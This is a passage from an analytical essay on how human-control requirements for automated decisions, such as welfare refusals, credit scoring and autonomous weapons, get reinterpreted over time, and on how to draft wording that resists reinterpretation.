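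This result suggests that frequent overrides are not a reliable sign of healthy oversight. The professionals often rejected the AI's advice, but partly to suit their own preferences, and the AI's bias still influenced their choices. The stakes were low, however, with average earnings of about €6 in hiring and €4.40 in lending, and nobody had a manager waiting for the result. The fieldwork also dates from the summer of 2023. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which presents the findings to policymakers, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

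In a University of Washington experiment, people's choices of job candidates came to mirror the bias of an AI system, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview in each of four trials. They had no AI advice in the first trial, and in the others a simulated system gave them neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. One possible remedy reduced the bias by 13%.

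The two results may differ because of the candidates. In the Washington experiment, the four qualified candidates had equal credentials but names and affiliations that signalled race, so participants had little reason to prefer one over another and the AI's suggestion could sway them. Planted errors are of limited use in such cases because no single choice among equally qualified candidates is wrong. Discrimination becomes visible only when someone tallies many choices by group.

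### Whether reviewers can afford to refuse

Freedom to refuse is the hardest of the four to measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a useful test, which is whether reviewers with a target for how many cases they complete can override the system without harming their careers. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, and one of them had rejected 121,000 claims in two months. A doctor who opened every file would have looked very slow, though the scorecard does not prove that the company penalised slower doctors. In Gaza, an intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews described constant pressure to provide more targets.

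An investigator can compare the pay, ratings and promotions of reviewers who override often with those of reviewers who rarely do. The investigator can also count the steps each decision requires. If approval takes one click but an override needs a written reason and a supervisor's signature, refusing takes longer than approving. In the invented office, a reviewer who spends five minutes on one doubtful case has used up the time for fifteen cases. A full queue can therefore have much the same effect as a rule against refusing.

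Anonymous interviews can uncover pressures that don't appear in personnel records. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the Joint Research Centre's team found that participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Someone with that attitude may never refuse, and so never learn whether refusal is penalized.

Reviewers may be free to refuse but never do so. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, argues that a kill switch the operator will never touch is not enough for meaningful control. He suggests an interface that makes the user check other sources for civilians near a target before approving an attack. This would leave a record of the check, although users could learn to click through it. Uber lost a case in Amsterdam in which it could not prove that its reviewers had a real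 influence on the result, which suggests that courts may also want evidence that reviewers use their freedom to refuse.

### Comparing then and now

Ideally, an organisation would take all four measures when it adopts a standard and repeat them after each change of software, staffing or workload. A single later test can mislead because people's habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

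Few organisations will have measured anything at the start, but old staffing records often allow a rough estimate. If the invented office once had 30 reviewers for 2,880 cases a day, they had at most five minutes per case on average, and less if they had other duties. For recent years, logs may record the time spent on each case. The investigator should look at the shortest reviews as well as the average, because a 20-second average can come from reviewers who spend ten minutes on a few cases and two seconds on the rest.

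Changes in the override rate are harder to interpret because the software changes too. Suppose the office's override rate fell from 5% to 1% after an upgrade. If the old system was wrong in 8% of cases, reviewers were catching at most 63% of its errors. If the new system is wrong in 1.5% of cases, they could be catching up to 67%, so the fall is not evidence of weaker review. But if the error rate is still 8%, they are now catching at most 13%.

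## Judging whether a new reading has changed what humans must decide

Suppose an investigator shows that the benefits agency's caseworkers once spent five minutes on each claimant and now approve a hundred names at a time. The agency's lawyers reply that a caseworker still decides every refusal, as the rule requires. Both sides accept the facts and the wording of the rule, but they disagree about whether approving a batch is the same decision as refusing a claimant.

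### Comparing two lists

To settle the question, the investigator can list the decisions a human had to make under the baseline meaning, make a second list for the new reading, and match the entries. Each entry needs four details:

- the unit, which may be one target or claimant, or a whole class of them
- the timing of the decision
- the information the person must have
- the person's power to refuse

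If a decision is on the list for the old reading but not on the list for the new one, the new reading has removed it, even if the standard's wording still seems to require it. A decision that is only on the new list has been added. A decision may also stay on both lists, but humans may make it earlier or with less information under the new reading, which weakens the requirement without removing it.

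When it is hard to tell whether two entries match, one way is to ask which facts could have changed the answer. Under the agency's old practice, a caseworker who learned that a claimant had missed an appointment because of a stroke could grant the claim. A caseworker who approves a batch never learns about the stroke, so it cannot affect the result. That caseworker decides only whether the batch may go out, and nobody decides whether this claimant should lose the benefit.

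The lists should include only decisions that a human has to make. If the new screen lets caseworkers open a claimant's file but does not require it, the individual decision has become optional and comes off the list. Some standards require only that humans have the opportunity to exercise judgment. Directive 3000.09, for example, says weapons must "allow" it. For these standards, the lists should include the decisions that a design must leave open to a human.

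People no longer decide each case individually, whether the agency's managers adopted a new reading of the requirement or applied an old one to a faster machine.

### The case for the lifecycle reading

The lifecycle reading is hard to judge by this test because some of its defenders deny that it removes any human decision. One of them, Tim McFarland, argues in *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on an ICRC blog whose contributors do not speak for the organisation, that an autonomous weapon is a computer running software that people wrote. The software determines when the weapon attacks and how it responds to changes, so, he reasons, people control the weapon through it even when nobody is watching. On this view, rather than choosing between a human decision and a machine decision, a commander always chooses between a decision that a human makes during the attack and a decision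 process that humans defined earlier.

In McFarland's view, software may not always be enough, because attackers must still do everything feasible to spare civilians, and in some operations that may require a good deal of direct human involvement. Meaningful human control is then whatever mix of human and technical measures keeps an operation within the law and the commander's intent. People who want a human involved for other reasons, such as the dignity of those under attack, should ask for that as a separate requirement.

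Lena Trabucco defends a similar view in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In Trabucco's imagined example, a Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. While the operator is still deciding, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful human control, because developers had set the limits of the drone's behaviour and a campaign planner had allowed it to strike in remote areas. Humans can therefore exercise control at three stages: design, operational planning and tactical use.

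Trabucco also argues that requiring a person to authorise each attack, as Article 36 proposed, defeats the purpose of an autonomous weapon. People supervising a machine struggle to keep up when it acts quickly and to stay alert when it is idle. The way information is displayed can also sway them. For example, an operator may react differently to a 95% chance that a target is hostile than to a 5% chance that it is not. Trabucco calls meaningful human control "a moving target" and does not claim that the three stages together achieve it.

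### From one target to a class of targets

McFarland concedes that operators of an autonomous weapon might make much the same decisions as before, down to individual targets, or might make "only broader, more policy-like decisions" and leave individual targets to the software. The outcome of the comparison depends largely on which they do. A policy-like decision covers a class of strikes rather than a single target. In Trabucco's example, the planner decided that the drone could strike in remote areas, but nobody decided that it should strike the particular vehicle. The planner could not have decided that without knowing the vehicle existed.

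McFarland could answer that the programmers decided about the vehicle when they wrote the rule that selected it. But the operator, unlike the programmers, could have decided differently because of a fact that the programmers had not foreseen.

However, a decision made early can still be narrow. Merel Ekelhof, also writing on the ICRC's blog, describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound through cloud and heavy rain. The pilot typically does not see the compound, gather intelligence about it or do any legal analysis. A computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. Drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, Ekelhof concludes that armed forces distribute control among many people, so a debate about the operator alone leaves out most of that control.

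This example seems to support the lifecycle reading, since a pilot in an ordinary aircraft may do little more than Kakko's operator with the yes-or-no button. But military staff had vetted that particular compound before take-off. The decision about an individual target stays on the list if several people share it, but not if a commander approves attacks on "any radar in this valley". Ekelhof's evidence therefore supports letting other people decide earlier, but does not show that approving a class of targets amounts to deciding on each one.

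*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) uses a five-level scale, adapted from Noel Sharkey, that helps to locate a change in what humans must decide. The last column of the table adds what a human must decide at each level.

| Level | Arrangement | Required human decision about each target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the targets and starts the attack | Whether to attack it |
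| 2 | Software suggests targets and a human chooses among them | Whether to choose it |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve it | Whether to approve it |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a supervisor can stop it | None, though the supervisor may step in |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks within goals set at planning or activation | None |

Level 3 is the last level that requires a human decision, because at level 4 a human's silence is enough for the system to proceed. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept level 4 for defensive systems that shoot down shells and missiles, but they reject level 5. They are judging which arrangements are acceptable, whereas the comparison shows only what has changed.

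### The case against it

Amoroso and Tamburrini object to the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, under which commanders can exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. They accept that this may work when planners know the targets in advance and can map them reliably, but it works badly for targets that appear during an operation. The Harpy NG, an Israeli radar-hunting drone, can circle for up to nine hours, and in that time an enemy may move a radar next to a school. The state would still owe civilians a duty of care, but nobody acting for it could influence the attack.

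Amoroso and Tamburrini think limits on area and duration do not solve this problem unless they are so tight that each targeting decision can be reliably traced to a human. If an operator fires a salvo of guided missiles at a specific line of tanks, the operator has chosen those tanks, even if the missiles coordinate to avoid hitting the same one. The British Brimstone missile can instead search a "kill box" that an operator has marked out. The operator needs to believe that the box contains valid targets, but the missile selects them. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case. An earlier Brimstone that worked only in this way did not fit the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

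Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, focus on the power to refuse. They acknowledge that "meaningful human control" can cover involvement at any stage of a system's life, but use it more narrowly to mean that an operator must be able to intervene in the targeting decision itself. Their argument relies on a story that the philosopher Michael Walzer took from George Orwell. During the Spanish Civil War, Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers, although shooting him would have been lawful.

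The law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them, so a soldier decides both whether an attack is lawful and whether to carry it out. Software might one day assess legality well, and Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that it can. But under the lifecycle reading, no one has to decide whether to spare a particular person whom the law allows the weapon to kill. The commander can refuse to release the weapon, but not because a target has his trousers down, since only the weapon's sensors will ever detect him.

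The argument has limits, some of which Shany and Shereshevsky admit. If autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, that benefit might outweigh it, and engineers might build restraint into the weapons. Shany and Shereshevsky also set a low standard for refusal. They regard soldiers who defer to an AI system's recommendations as still having a choice, because the soldiers can still formally reject them. By that standard, Kakko's operator can refuse too. The comparison needs a stricter standard, based on whether the person has enough time and information to refuse, because otherwise a token review would pass.

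### Whether anyone agreed to control individual attacks

A stronger reply from defenders of the lifecycle reading is that states never agreed to require human control over individual attacks. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, describes three imaginary states that could all endorse the phrase. State X thinks a person must approve each of a weapon's actions, State Y thinks a person must be able to veto them, and State Z thinks the original programming is enough. An American delegate reportedly came close to State Z's position at the Geneva talks of May 2014. According to a blog post that Crootof cites, the delegate implied that humans would of course control autonomous weapons because they are responsible for programming them.

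If State Z's view is the baseline, the first list never contained a decision about each target, so the lifecycle reading removes nothing. This reply is sound, and the disagreements recorded in Geneva support it. The investigator therefore has to make a separate comparison for each reading that someone held at adoption. The lifecycle reading does remove a decision if the baseline is Article 36's 2013 proposal.

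The reply doesn't show that State Z was right, and it doesn't help with standards whose baseline is clear, such as the driver's duty of control in the 1968 road convention. A state that says it always held State Z's view should also be able to prove it. Australia can cite its 2019 paper. A government without such a document would have to rely on its practice, and if a human had approved every target for all its weapons, that practice would be evidence against its claim.

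Critics can also overstate how much control people had over earlier weapons. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control listed full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack among its minimum conditions for meaningful human control. Crootof quotes the Center for a New American Security's reply that people have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since the invention of the catapult, and that nobody could ever call back a thrown rock. With most projectiles, then, people could refuse to attack only before launch. A weapon that searches for its own targets differs from these projectiles because launching it does not settle what it will hit.

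### SCHUFA and the longer list

The SCHUFA cases added to what a human must decide. Between the German ruling of 2014 and the Luxembourg ruling of 2023, the bank employee still decided on one applicant at a time, before the refusal. But to keep a refusal outside Article 22, the employee now needs evidence other than the score and real power to depart from the score.

The 2023 ruling also added a decision for humans to make, because an applicant whose score settles the outcome may now be entitled to have a human reconsider that outcome. The baseline for both additions is the 2014 reading, not what the EU's legislators meant in 2016.

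### Arguments for letting meaning change

A reading that adds or removes a decision may still be legitimate. Lawyers have long argued over whether interpreters should update a text, and much of that debate concerns American statutes and the US Constitution.

*Dynamic Statutory Interpretation* (Eskridge, 1987) argues that courts should read a statute in light of present conditions as well as its text and history, and give present conditions more weight as circumstances move away from what legislators expected. *Hypnotized by images of the past* (Bell, 2002) summarises the theory as urging courts to stop acting as "faithful agents" of the legislature that passed the law. The theory suits a word like "decide" because a judge may find that legislators had no intention about software that reads files.

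Strauss (2001), in *The Irrelevance of Constitutional Amendments*, made a bolder claim about the US Constitution, which is far harder to amend than a statute. He argued that the American constitutional order would look little different without a formal amendment process. For example, Congress proposed an amendment in 1924 that would have let it regulate child labour. Too few states ratified it, but in 1941 the Supreme Court still upheld a federal law that restricted child labour.

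In *The Relevance of Constitutional Amendments*, Denning and Vile accept that amendments are often neither necessary nor sufficient for constitutional change, but argue that they are still relevant. Road traffic law supports their view, at least for treaties, because the 2022 amendment on automated driving attached conditions that could not have come from reinterpreting the word "driver".

Crootof sees benefits in vague wording. States can often agree on a principle first and work out its content later, as they did with the right to life despite their differences over abortion and capital punishment. A vague term can also exclude extreme cases while leaving room to adapt to new technology. The law of war prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and campaigners argued that this already covered anti-personnel landmines. The United States replied that mines which destroy or deactivate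 themselves are not inherently unlawful. Crootof accepts such good-faith disagreement, but would require any interpretation to meet a minimum drawn from existing humanitarian law.

Regulators may have the strongest claim to update a text's meaning. According to *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation in the Administrative State*, dynamic interpretation is the only plausible approach for an agency that makes rules and enforces a statute, and the usual objections to it have little force there. This is persuasive for a question like the ICO's about spot checks, which somebody had to settle. It is less persuasive as a reason for courts to defer to an agency's reading, and in the United States *Loper Bright* has largely ended that deference.

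### Consent, notice and self-interest

Originalists, who hold that a text keeps the meaning it had at adoption, object that nobody consented to the new one. In *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019), a dispute between a trucking company and a driver it treated as an independent contractor, the U.S. Supreme Court had to interpret the phrase "contracts of employment" in a 1925 arbitration law. SCOTUSblog reports that the company argued that modern usage limits the phrase to the relationship between master and servant. The Court applied the 1925 meaning, which covered any agreement to perform work. It reasoned that courts which freely gave old terms new meanings would risk amending statutes outside the procedure the Constitution prescribes and upsetting the expectations of people who had relied on the old rules.

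D'Amato (1996), in *The Injustice of Dynamic Statutory Interpretation*, puts more weight on notice. A court judges past conduct, so any update it makes to the law applies to people who could not have known about it. D'Amato's main example is *School Board v. Arline* (1987). A Florida school board had dismissed a teacher with recurrent tuberculosis, and the Supreme Court held that someone with a contagious disease could count as handicapped under a 1973 law. A lower court later told the board to reinstate her or pay her $768,724.

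Protecting people's reliance on the law can mean keeping a newer reading instead of the oldest one. *Reliance Interests in Statutory and Constitutional Interpretation* (2023) argues that reliance favours continuity, but also evolves and can therefore support orderly updating. For example, a lender that has spent three years adapting its procedures to the SCHUFA judgment now relies on that judgment.

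A further worry is that the body bound by a human-control standard may also interpret it. Amoroso and Tamburrini approve of much of Directive 3000.09, but note that it lets senior officials override its policy, so a weapon that fails review today might pass later. An override at least requires a senior official to make a decision, while a looser reading of "appropriate" may leave no record of one.

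Shany and Shereshevsky have a related concern about the law of war, which states have great influence in interpreting. They worry that if humanitarian groups can derive a duty of human control from the general principle of humanity, military lawyers can use the principle of military necessity just as broadly, for instance to justify attacks on a militant group's financial assets. Although Shany and Shereshevsky want more human control, they would therefore prefer that states write new rules rather than reinterpret existing ones.

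### Whether the objections apply to stricter readings

The objections about consent and notice apply whether a new reading increases protection or reduces it. D'Amato objected to a reading that gave workers more protection, and SCHUFA, whose practice had been in line with the 2014 ruling, could make the same complaint. In *New Prime*, by contrast, the old meaning protected the driver and the modern one would have helped the company. Anyone who welcomes the EU Court of Justice's broad reading of "decision" therefore can't reject a military's new reading of "judgment" just because it is new. Prakash similarly argues that if practice can change the structure of government under the US Constitution, it can amend constitutional rights too.

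Who suffers from a lack of notice depends on whether the new reading is stricter or looser. A stricter reading surprises the organisation that has to comply, which often has lawyers and can appeal. A looser one affects the people the standard protects, and they may never find out. For example, a claimant whose refusal was approved in a batch could receive the same letter as one whose file a caseworker had read.

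The objection about self-interest applies less evenly to strict and loose readings. An army that reads its own duties more strictly usually gives something up, so there is less reason to suspect its motives. But a regulator that reads a rule strictly may be enlarging its own power, and a state may favour a strict reading of a treaty because that reading restricts weapons only its rivals have. It makes sense to suspect whoever gains from a reading, whether strict or loose.

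Sometimes a court has to apply a word in a new way to keep its protection the same. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), Justice Antonin Scalia, a prominent originalist, held that police had carried out a "search" when they used a thermal imager from public property. Boston Review cites the case as evidence that originalists drop their method when their own principles favour a different result. A more charitable view is that Scalia was preserving the privacy people had before such devices existed. A judge who prohibited batch approval at the benefits agency could likewise argue that the new ruling restored the decision about each claimant that the rule originally required.

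How easily a text can be amended should also matter. Stack (2004) argues that democratic and rule-of-law values support different approaches to statutes and constitutions, and a similar distinction seems right for human-control standards. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive at any time, so it has little excuse for changing the directive's meaning through interpretation, whereas parties to a treaty that they can amend only by consensus have a better excuse.

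### Changed, authorised and good

People disputing a reinterpretation often confuse three questions that need different evidence: whether the meaning changed, whether the change was authorised, and whether it was good. Comparing the two lists shows whether the meaning changed, and the rules on who may interpret a text show whether anyone had the authority to change it. Whether the change was good depends partly on results, such as the number of wrongful refusals or civilian deaths, and partly on how much people value having a human decide.

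Whether someone had the authority to make a change and whether the change was good can have different answers in the same case. If the benefits agency's rule is a statute, the manager who introduced batches removed a decision without the authority to do so. But the change might still have been good if a random sample showed that the new software made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers had. That would be a reason to ask the legislature to amend the rule, but it would not make batch approval comply with the existing one. In SCHUFA, the court plainly had the authority to read "decision" broadly, but that does not settle whether the broad reading was the best remedy.

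A weapon can also be objectionable when the meaning of a requirement has not changed. A state that has held since the first negotiations that programming is a form of human control is not reinterpreting the requirement when it releases a drone to hunt for targets on its own. A critic who accuses the state of changing the standard will probably lose, and would do better to argue that the standard was too weak from the start.

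## Wording that leaves less room for reinterpretation

The benefits agency's rule requires only that a human decide every refusal. If the wording had been "a caseworker must read the claimant's file before refusing the claim", the agency would have had to break or amend the rule to switch to batches. But exact wording takes longer to write and agree on, and it can forbid arrangements that nobody objects to.

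### When precision pays

Kaplow reasons that a rule usually takes more effort to create than a standard, because someone must work out in advance what people should do. A standard takes more effort to use, because everyone who follows it, and any judge who later applies it, must work that out again. Precision is therefore most worthwhile where the same question comes up often.

Suppose the agency would need 1,000 more hours to settle on a minimum review than to write "adequate review", and the minimum would save ten hours of argument each time an office asked what was adequate. The agency would recover the extra hours after 100 questions, or in about a year at two a week. A defence ministry that applied a similar standard to five new weapons a year would need twenty years, and the rule might be obsolete by then.

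This calculation assumes that people who apply a standard are trying to find the right answer. An army that interprets its own duties may prefer a convenient answer, and outsiders seldom know enough about its operations to judge how much a stricter answer would have hampered them. That is a reason to be precise even about questions that rarely come up.

### The act, the person and the moment

The adjectives "meaningful", "appropriate" and "effective" describe how good the control should be but not what anyone has to do. A drafter can replace the adjective with an act, such as requiring caseworkers to "examine the file and decide whether to grant the claim". An investigator can then check whether caseworkers opened the files. But a better method of review that nobody foresaw may not fit the description.

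Defining one vague adjective tends to introduce others. The Center for a New American Security broke meaningful human control down into informed decisions, sufficient information, and proper testing and training. Crootof expects states to argue about "informed", "sufficient" and "proper" instead of "meaningful", but still counts this as progress. It probably is, since it is easier to collect evidence about an operator's training than about whether control was meaningful.

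A single verb can also change what a requirement demands. At the last session of the Geneva expert group, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Red Cross pointed out that two of the draft's measures used the word "can", so people had to be able to limit a weapon's effects but did not necessarily have to do so. The United States, which wanted looser wording elsewhere, called "can" too weak here, because being able to limit harm does not satisfy the law of war.

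The same draft allowed a weapon to change its mission substantially if "a human" authorised it. Belgium feared that the weapon could send its request to an employee of the manufacturer, and proposed "a human operating the system" instead. Two academic delegations suggested that a neighbouring paragraph refer to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase from existing humanitarian law that also covers planners. The United States warned that the people who can limit a weapon's effects may not be the people responsible for its use. Naming one person can therefore put the duty on someone who cannot carry it out. This would happen under a rule that required Ekelhof's F-16 pilot to judge the military compound, because other people had studied it.

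The drafter also has to specify what the person decides. "Whether to refuse this claimant" is safer than "whether to approve refusals", which could cover a hundred claimants at once.

The moment of decision is harder to specify. Finland objected to Ireland's phrase "throughout the operation of the system" because every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack. A drafter could write "until the operator can no longer stop the attack" instead. But a manufacturer could then bring that point forward by building a weapon that nobody can recall, so the text would also have to require some means of recall.

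### Information, time and the power to refuse

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) describes three ways the person in charge of a weapon can lack awareness. They may not understand the system, they may trust it too much, or they may know too little about its surroundings. A drafter can reduce the first and third problems by listing what the person must know, such as how often the software misidentifies vehicles and when someone last checked the area for civilians. Such a list is less likely to reduce excessive trust.

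A requirement that a person have certain information can become impossible to meet, so it may be better to narrow the decision until the person needs to know less. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus that has been carrying soldiers may have gone back to carrying ordinary passengers by the time a weapon strikes it, but a tank remains a military objective. The operator would still have to know whether civilians were nearby. The restriction would also stop an army from using autonomous weapons against a building that enemy troops had taken over.

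"Sufficient time" adds little to a standard unless the drafter ties it to a task. If the standard requires "enough time to read the file, check anything doubtful and reject the claim", the required time grows with the difficulty of the case. Managers would find it harder to plan staffing around that standard than around a fixed number of minutes.

A power to refuse has to include more than formal authority, because if the text mentions only authority, the agency can still make rejecting a recommendation much slower than approving it. The system also has to comply with the refusal. Pakistan told the Geneva meeting that care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act. If the duty is only to act with care, a diligent commander fulfills it regardless of what the weapon could do.

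The United States suggested "measures to the extent feasible to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement". This covers more than an off switch, but a state could build a weapon without a radio link and then argue that cancelling its attacks was not feasible. Giving people a strong power to refuse also has a drawback, because they reject good recommendations too, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often did.

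### Saying what does not count

Exclusions are often the easiest way to make wording precise, because people can agree that one arrangement fails without agreeing on everything that would pass. The Geneva draft of July 2024 treated a weapon as autonomous even if it required "nominal human input" after activation. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) supported the clause as a guard against bad-faith interpretations and loopholes.

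People can disagree about the adjective "nominal", however, as they do about "meaningful". In 2026 Nigeria was still warning that the words "directly or indirectly" should not permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement". An exclusion is stronger if it describes conduct, for example "approving a refusal without reading the file is not a decision".

Any list of exclusions lets people argue that whatever it omits is allowed. If a rule excludes approval given without reading the file, a manager may claim that skimming the first page is enough. Introducing the list with "for example" weakens that argument but does not remove it.

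Drafters who doubt that any human review would be good enough can prohibit the system instead. The ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. Those are physical events, so they leave less room for interpretation than a duty to exercise judgment before attacking people. Such a ban also forbids uses that careful review might have made acceptable, though the ICRC thinks few such uses are realistic.

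### Numerical minimums

A requirement of "at least two minutes per file" cannot come to mean 20 seconds unless someone amends it. Numbers are also easy to check against a system's logs. But Kaplow warns that rules tend to cover too much and too little at once. A simple claim may need 30 seconds and a complicated one an hour, and a caseworker who has reached the minimum may stop there.

The minimum review time should come from a test if possible. Suppose reviewers caught 40% of planted errors in 20 seconds, 85% in two minutes and 87% in five. Two minutes would then be a defensible minimum, at least until the software or the cases changed.

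Weapons negotiators have mostly avoided numerical limits. The Red Cross noted that the Geneva measures set no maximum area or period for an autonomous weapon's operation. States also disagreed about limits without figures. An earlier draft mentioned the number of engagements a weapon could undertake by itself. Norway wanted this reference restored because stopping for reauthorisation would keep the weapon closer to its commander's intent, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. China found even references to scale, duration and area too limiting and wanted to keep only the types of target.

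### A fixed minimum with a flexible standard above it

A drafter can combine a fixed minimum with a general duty: "A caseworker must read each file for at least two minutes and carry out any further review the case requires." The minimum keeps review from shrinking to nothing, and the general duty covers difficult claims. It helps to add that two minutes will not always be enough, because otherwise the agency will probably treat the minimum as the whole duty.

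The minimum and the further review need to stay separate. Sri Lanka feared that armed forces would invoke "operational context" to lower the threshold for control. If context can affect only the further review, it can add to what people must do without reducing the minimum.

What the minimum requires matters more than whether there is one. The United States told the Geneva group that the law on attacks always requires three things: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's expected effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. Feasibility would affect how thorough these measures are but not whether people must take them. This is a real minimum, but a commander could meet it without deciding on any individual target.

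Crootof's minimum has the same gap. It would rule out any interpretation of meaningful human control that conflicts with the three main duties of targeting law, which are to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A definition that put soldiers and civilians at greater risk for the sake of more human control would fail. For example, a commander might have to choose between a precision-guided munition and a piloted bomber. The bomber may offer more human control, but the munition may be safer for civilians and for the attacking side.

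This minimum mainly guards against overly strict readings. Crootof's imaginary State Z, which counts programming as control, could satisfy it with a weapon that reliably obeyed targeting law. A drafter who wants a person to decide on each target has to require that separately.

In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a requirement for human control of weapons that varies with the circumstances. They object to formulas that treat a weapon searching for targets in a town the same as one shooting down rockets. By default, a human would have to select each target or choose it from a list suggested by software. States could agree on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules. The "if" part would cover the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part would set the level of human control.

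They suggest three adjustments:

- If people chose the target during planning, software may select it again and an operator need only approve the attack after confirming that nothing relevant has changed.
- If a system is purely defensive, such as Israel's Iron Dome or Germany's MANTIS, a supervisor's power to stop it is enough.
- If a weapon loiters, learns or operates in a swarm, its lower predictability is a strong reason to apply the default.

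Approval would also be the minimum for weapons that attack people or crewed targets in places without civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of a South Korean sentry robot near the North Korean border. Someone would still have to check whether the people it had detected were wounded or surrendering.

The main advantage of this design is that a government that wants less human control has to negotiate a new exception and cannot simply decide that less control is "appropriate". Governments then have reason to reinterpret the categories instead, and "purely defensive" could be read very broadly. The levels also specify who does each task but not how well, so a person who glances at a list and picks a target meets the default. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore add duties to train operators and to build systems whose reasoning people can follow, though in 2019 they conceded that engineers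 could not yet do the latter well for the more advanced AI.

### One phrase, redrafted three times

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" shows what each addition achieves. Here are three possible replacements:

1. "Before each attack, a commander or operator must decide whether to use force."
2. "Before each attack, a commander or operator must examine current information about a specific target, or a group of targets located together, and decide whether to attack it. Approving a category of targets does not count."
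3. The second version, followed by: "This examination must last at least two minutes, and longer if the information requires it. The person must be free to reject or postpone the attack, and the weapon must obey. Choices made in design, testing or programming do not count."

The table tests each version against three readings and one legitimate use. The legitimate use is Singapore's example of an air-defence system that has only seconds to respond to an incoming threat.

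| Wording | One commander approves a class of targets | A reviewer approves a target every 20 seconds | Design choices count as the judgment | Air defence in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original phrase | Allowed | Probably allowed | Arguable | Allowed |
| Version 1 | Arguable | Allowed | Blocked | Arguable |
| Version 2 | Blocked | Arguable | Blocked | Blocked |
| Version 3 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

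The original phrase does not specify whose judgment is meant. Directive 3000.09 names commanders and operators in the same sentence, which makes it harder to count the designers' judgment towards the requirement. A drafter who copied only the phrase would lose that protection.

Version 1 rules out the reading that relies on the designers by specifying who must decide and when, but it does little to prevent the other two readings. A commander could describe a week of strikes as one attack, and a reviewer who clicks "yes" after 20 seconds has still made a decision. For air defence, the effect of version 1 depends on whether each interception is a separate attack. Additional Protocol I counts defensive violence as an attack, so a strict reader could say that someone must decide whether to intercept each incoming missile.

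Version 2 specifies what counts as one decision and rules out approval by category. Its weak point is the word "examine", which an army could apply to the 20-second check in which an Israeli officer reportedly confirmed only that a target was male. A drafter could list the information the person must examine, but the list would have to suit everything from a warship to a single fighter.

Version 3 blocks the 20-second review because it sets a two-minute minimum, but it also blocks some things most people would want to allow. Troops under shellfire might have to wait two minutes for an operator to approve a strike on the guns, even if the operator had identified the guns at once.

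### Making room for air defence

Version 3 needs an exception for systems like Singapore's. Following Amoroso and Tamburrini, the exception might read: "The duty to examine each target does not apply to a system that can attack only incoming munitions, if a commander has limited its area and hours of operation and a supervisor can switch it off."

The supervisor has less power than it seems, because nobody could be expected to veto a particular interception with only seconds to act. The supervisor could switch the system off after seeing it make a mistake, which might prevent a second mistake but not the first.

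The exception lets a commander approve a class of targets and the system pick them out when the targets are incoming munitions, which version 2 prohibits in all other cases. That is tolerable because shells and rockets have nobody on board, although wreckage or a misidentified aircraft can still kill people. The exception also gives armed forces more reason to stretch "incoming munitions" than any other phrase. An officer may reasonably want to shoot down both an attack drone with a warhead, which probably qualifies, and a reconnaissance drone with only a camera, which does not.

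Other exceptions would follow. Crootof mentions cyber defence, where actions happen too fast for a person to approve each one. If the list of exceptions grew long enough, the two-minute rule would cover only slow operations that hardly needed it.

### Precise rules age badly

The American brake standard that required a "foot control" is an example of a precise rule that became outdated. A drafter can reduce this risk by describing the human's task rather than the equipment. For example, a requirement to "examine current information about the target" can still apply when a new kind of screen is introduced.

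Descriptions of the machine are easier to reinterpret, and in one case a longer description left more room for disagreement. The Geneva group's final report describes an autonomous weapon as a "combination" of weapons and technological components "operating together". According to a post on EJIL: Talk!, earlier drafts required the components to be integrated, which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The group's chair thought the new wording conveyed the same meaning. The post questions this, because different components in a network of sensors and weapons may find, check and strike each target, and the new wording might cover any of them.

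Still, vague standards also become outdated, and people are less likely to notice. Google could not avoid the "foot control" requirement without an exemption or a new rule, but if the standard had required "appropriate braking control", the regulator could have changed what drivers had to be able to do without amending the text. When a precise rule no longer fits, the mismatch is easy to see, which helps anyone trying to detect reinterpretation.

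### Precise rules invite formal compliance

A reviewer who has to spend two minutes on a file can meet that requirement without reading it. Pakistan similarly worried that the Geneva wording "provided they determine" might let a state treat a determination made in advance as a substitute for control.

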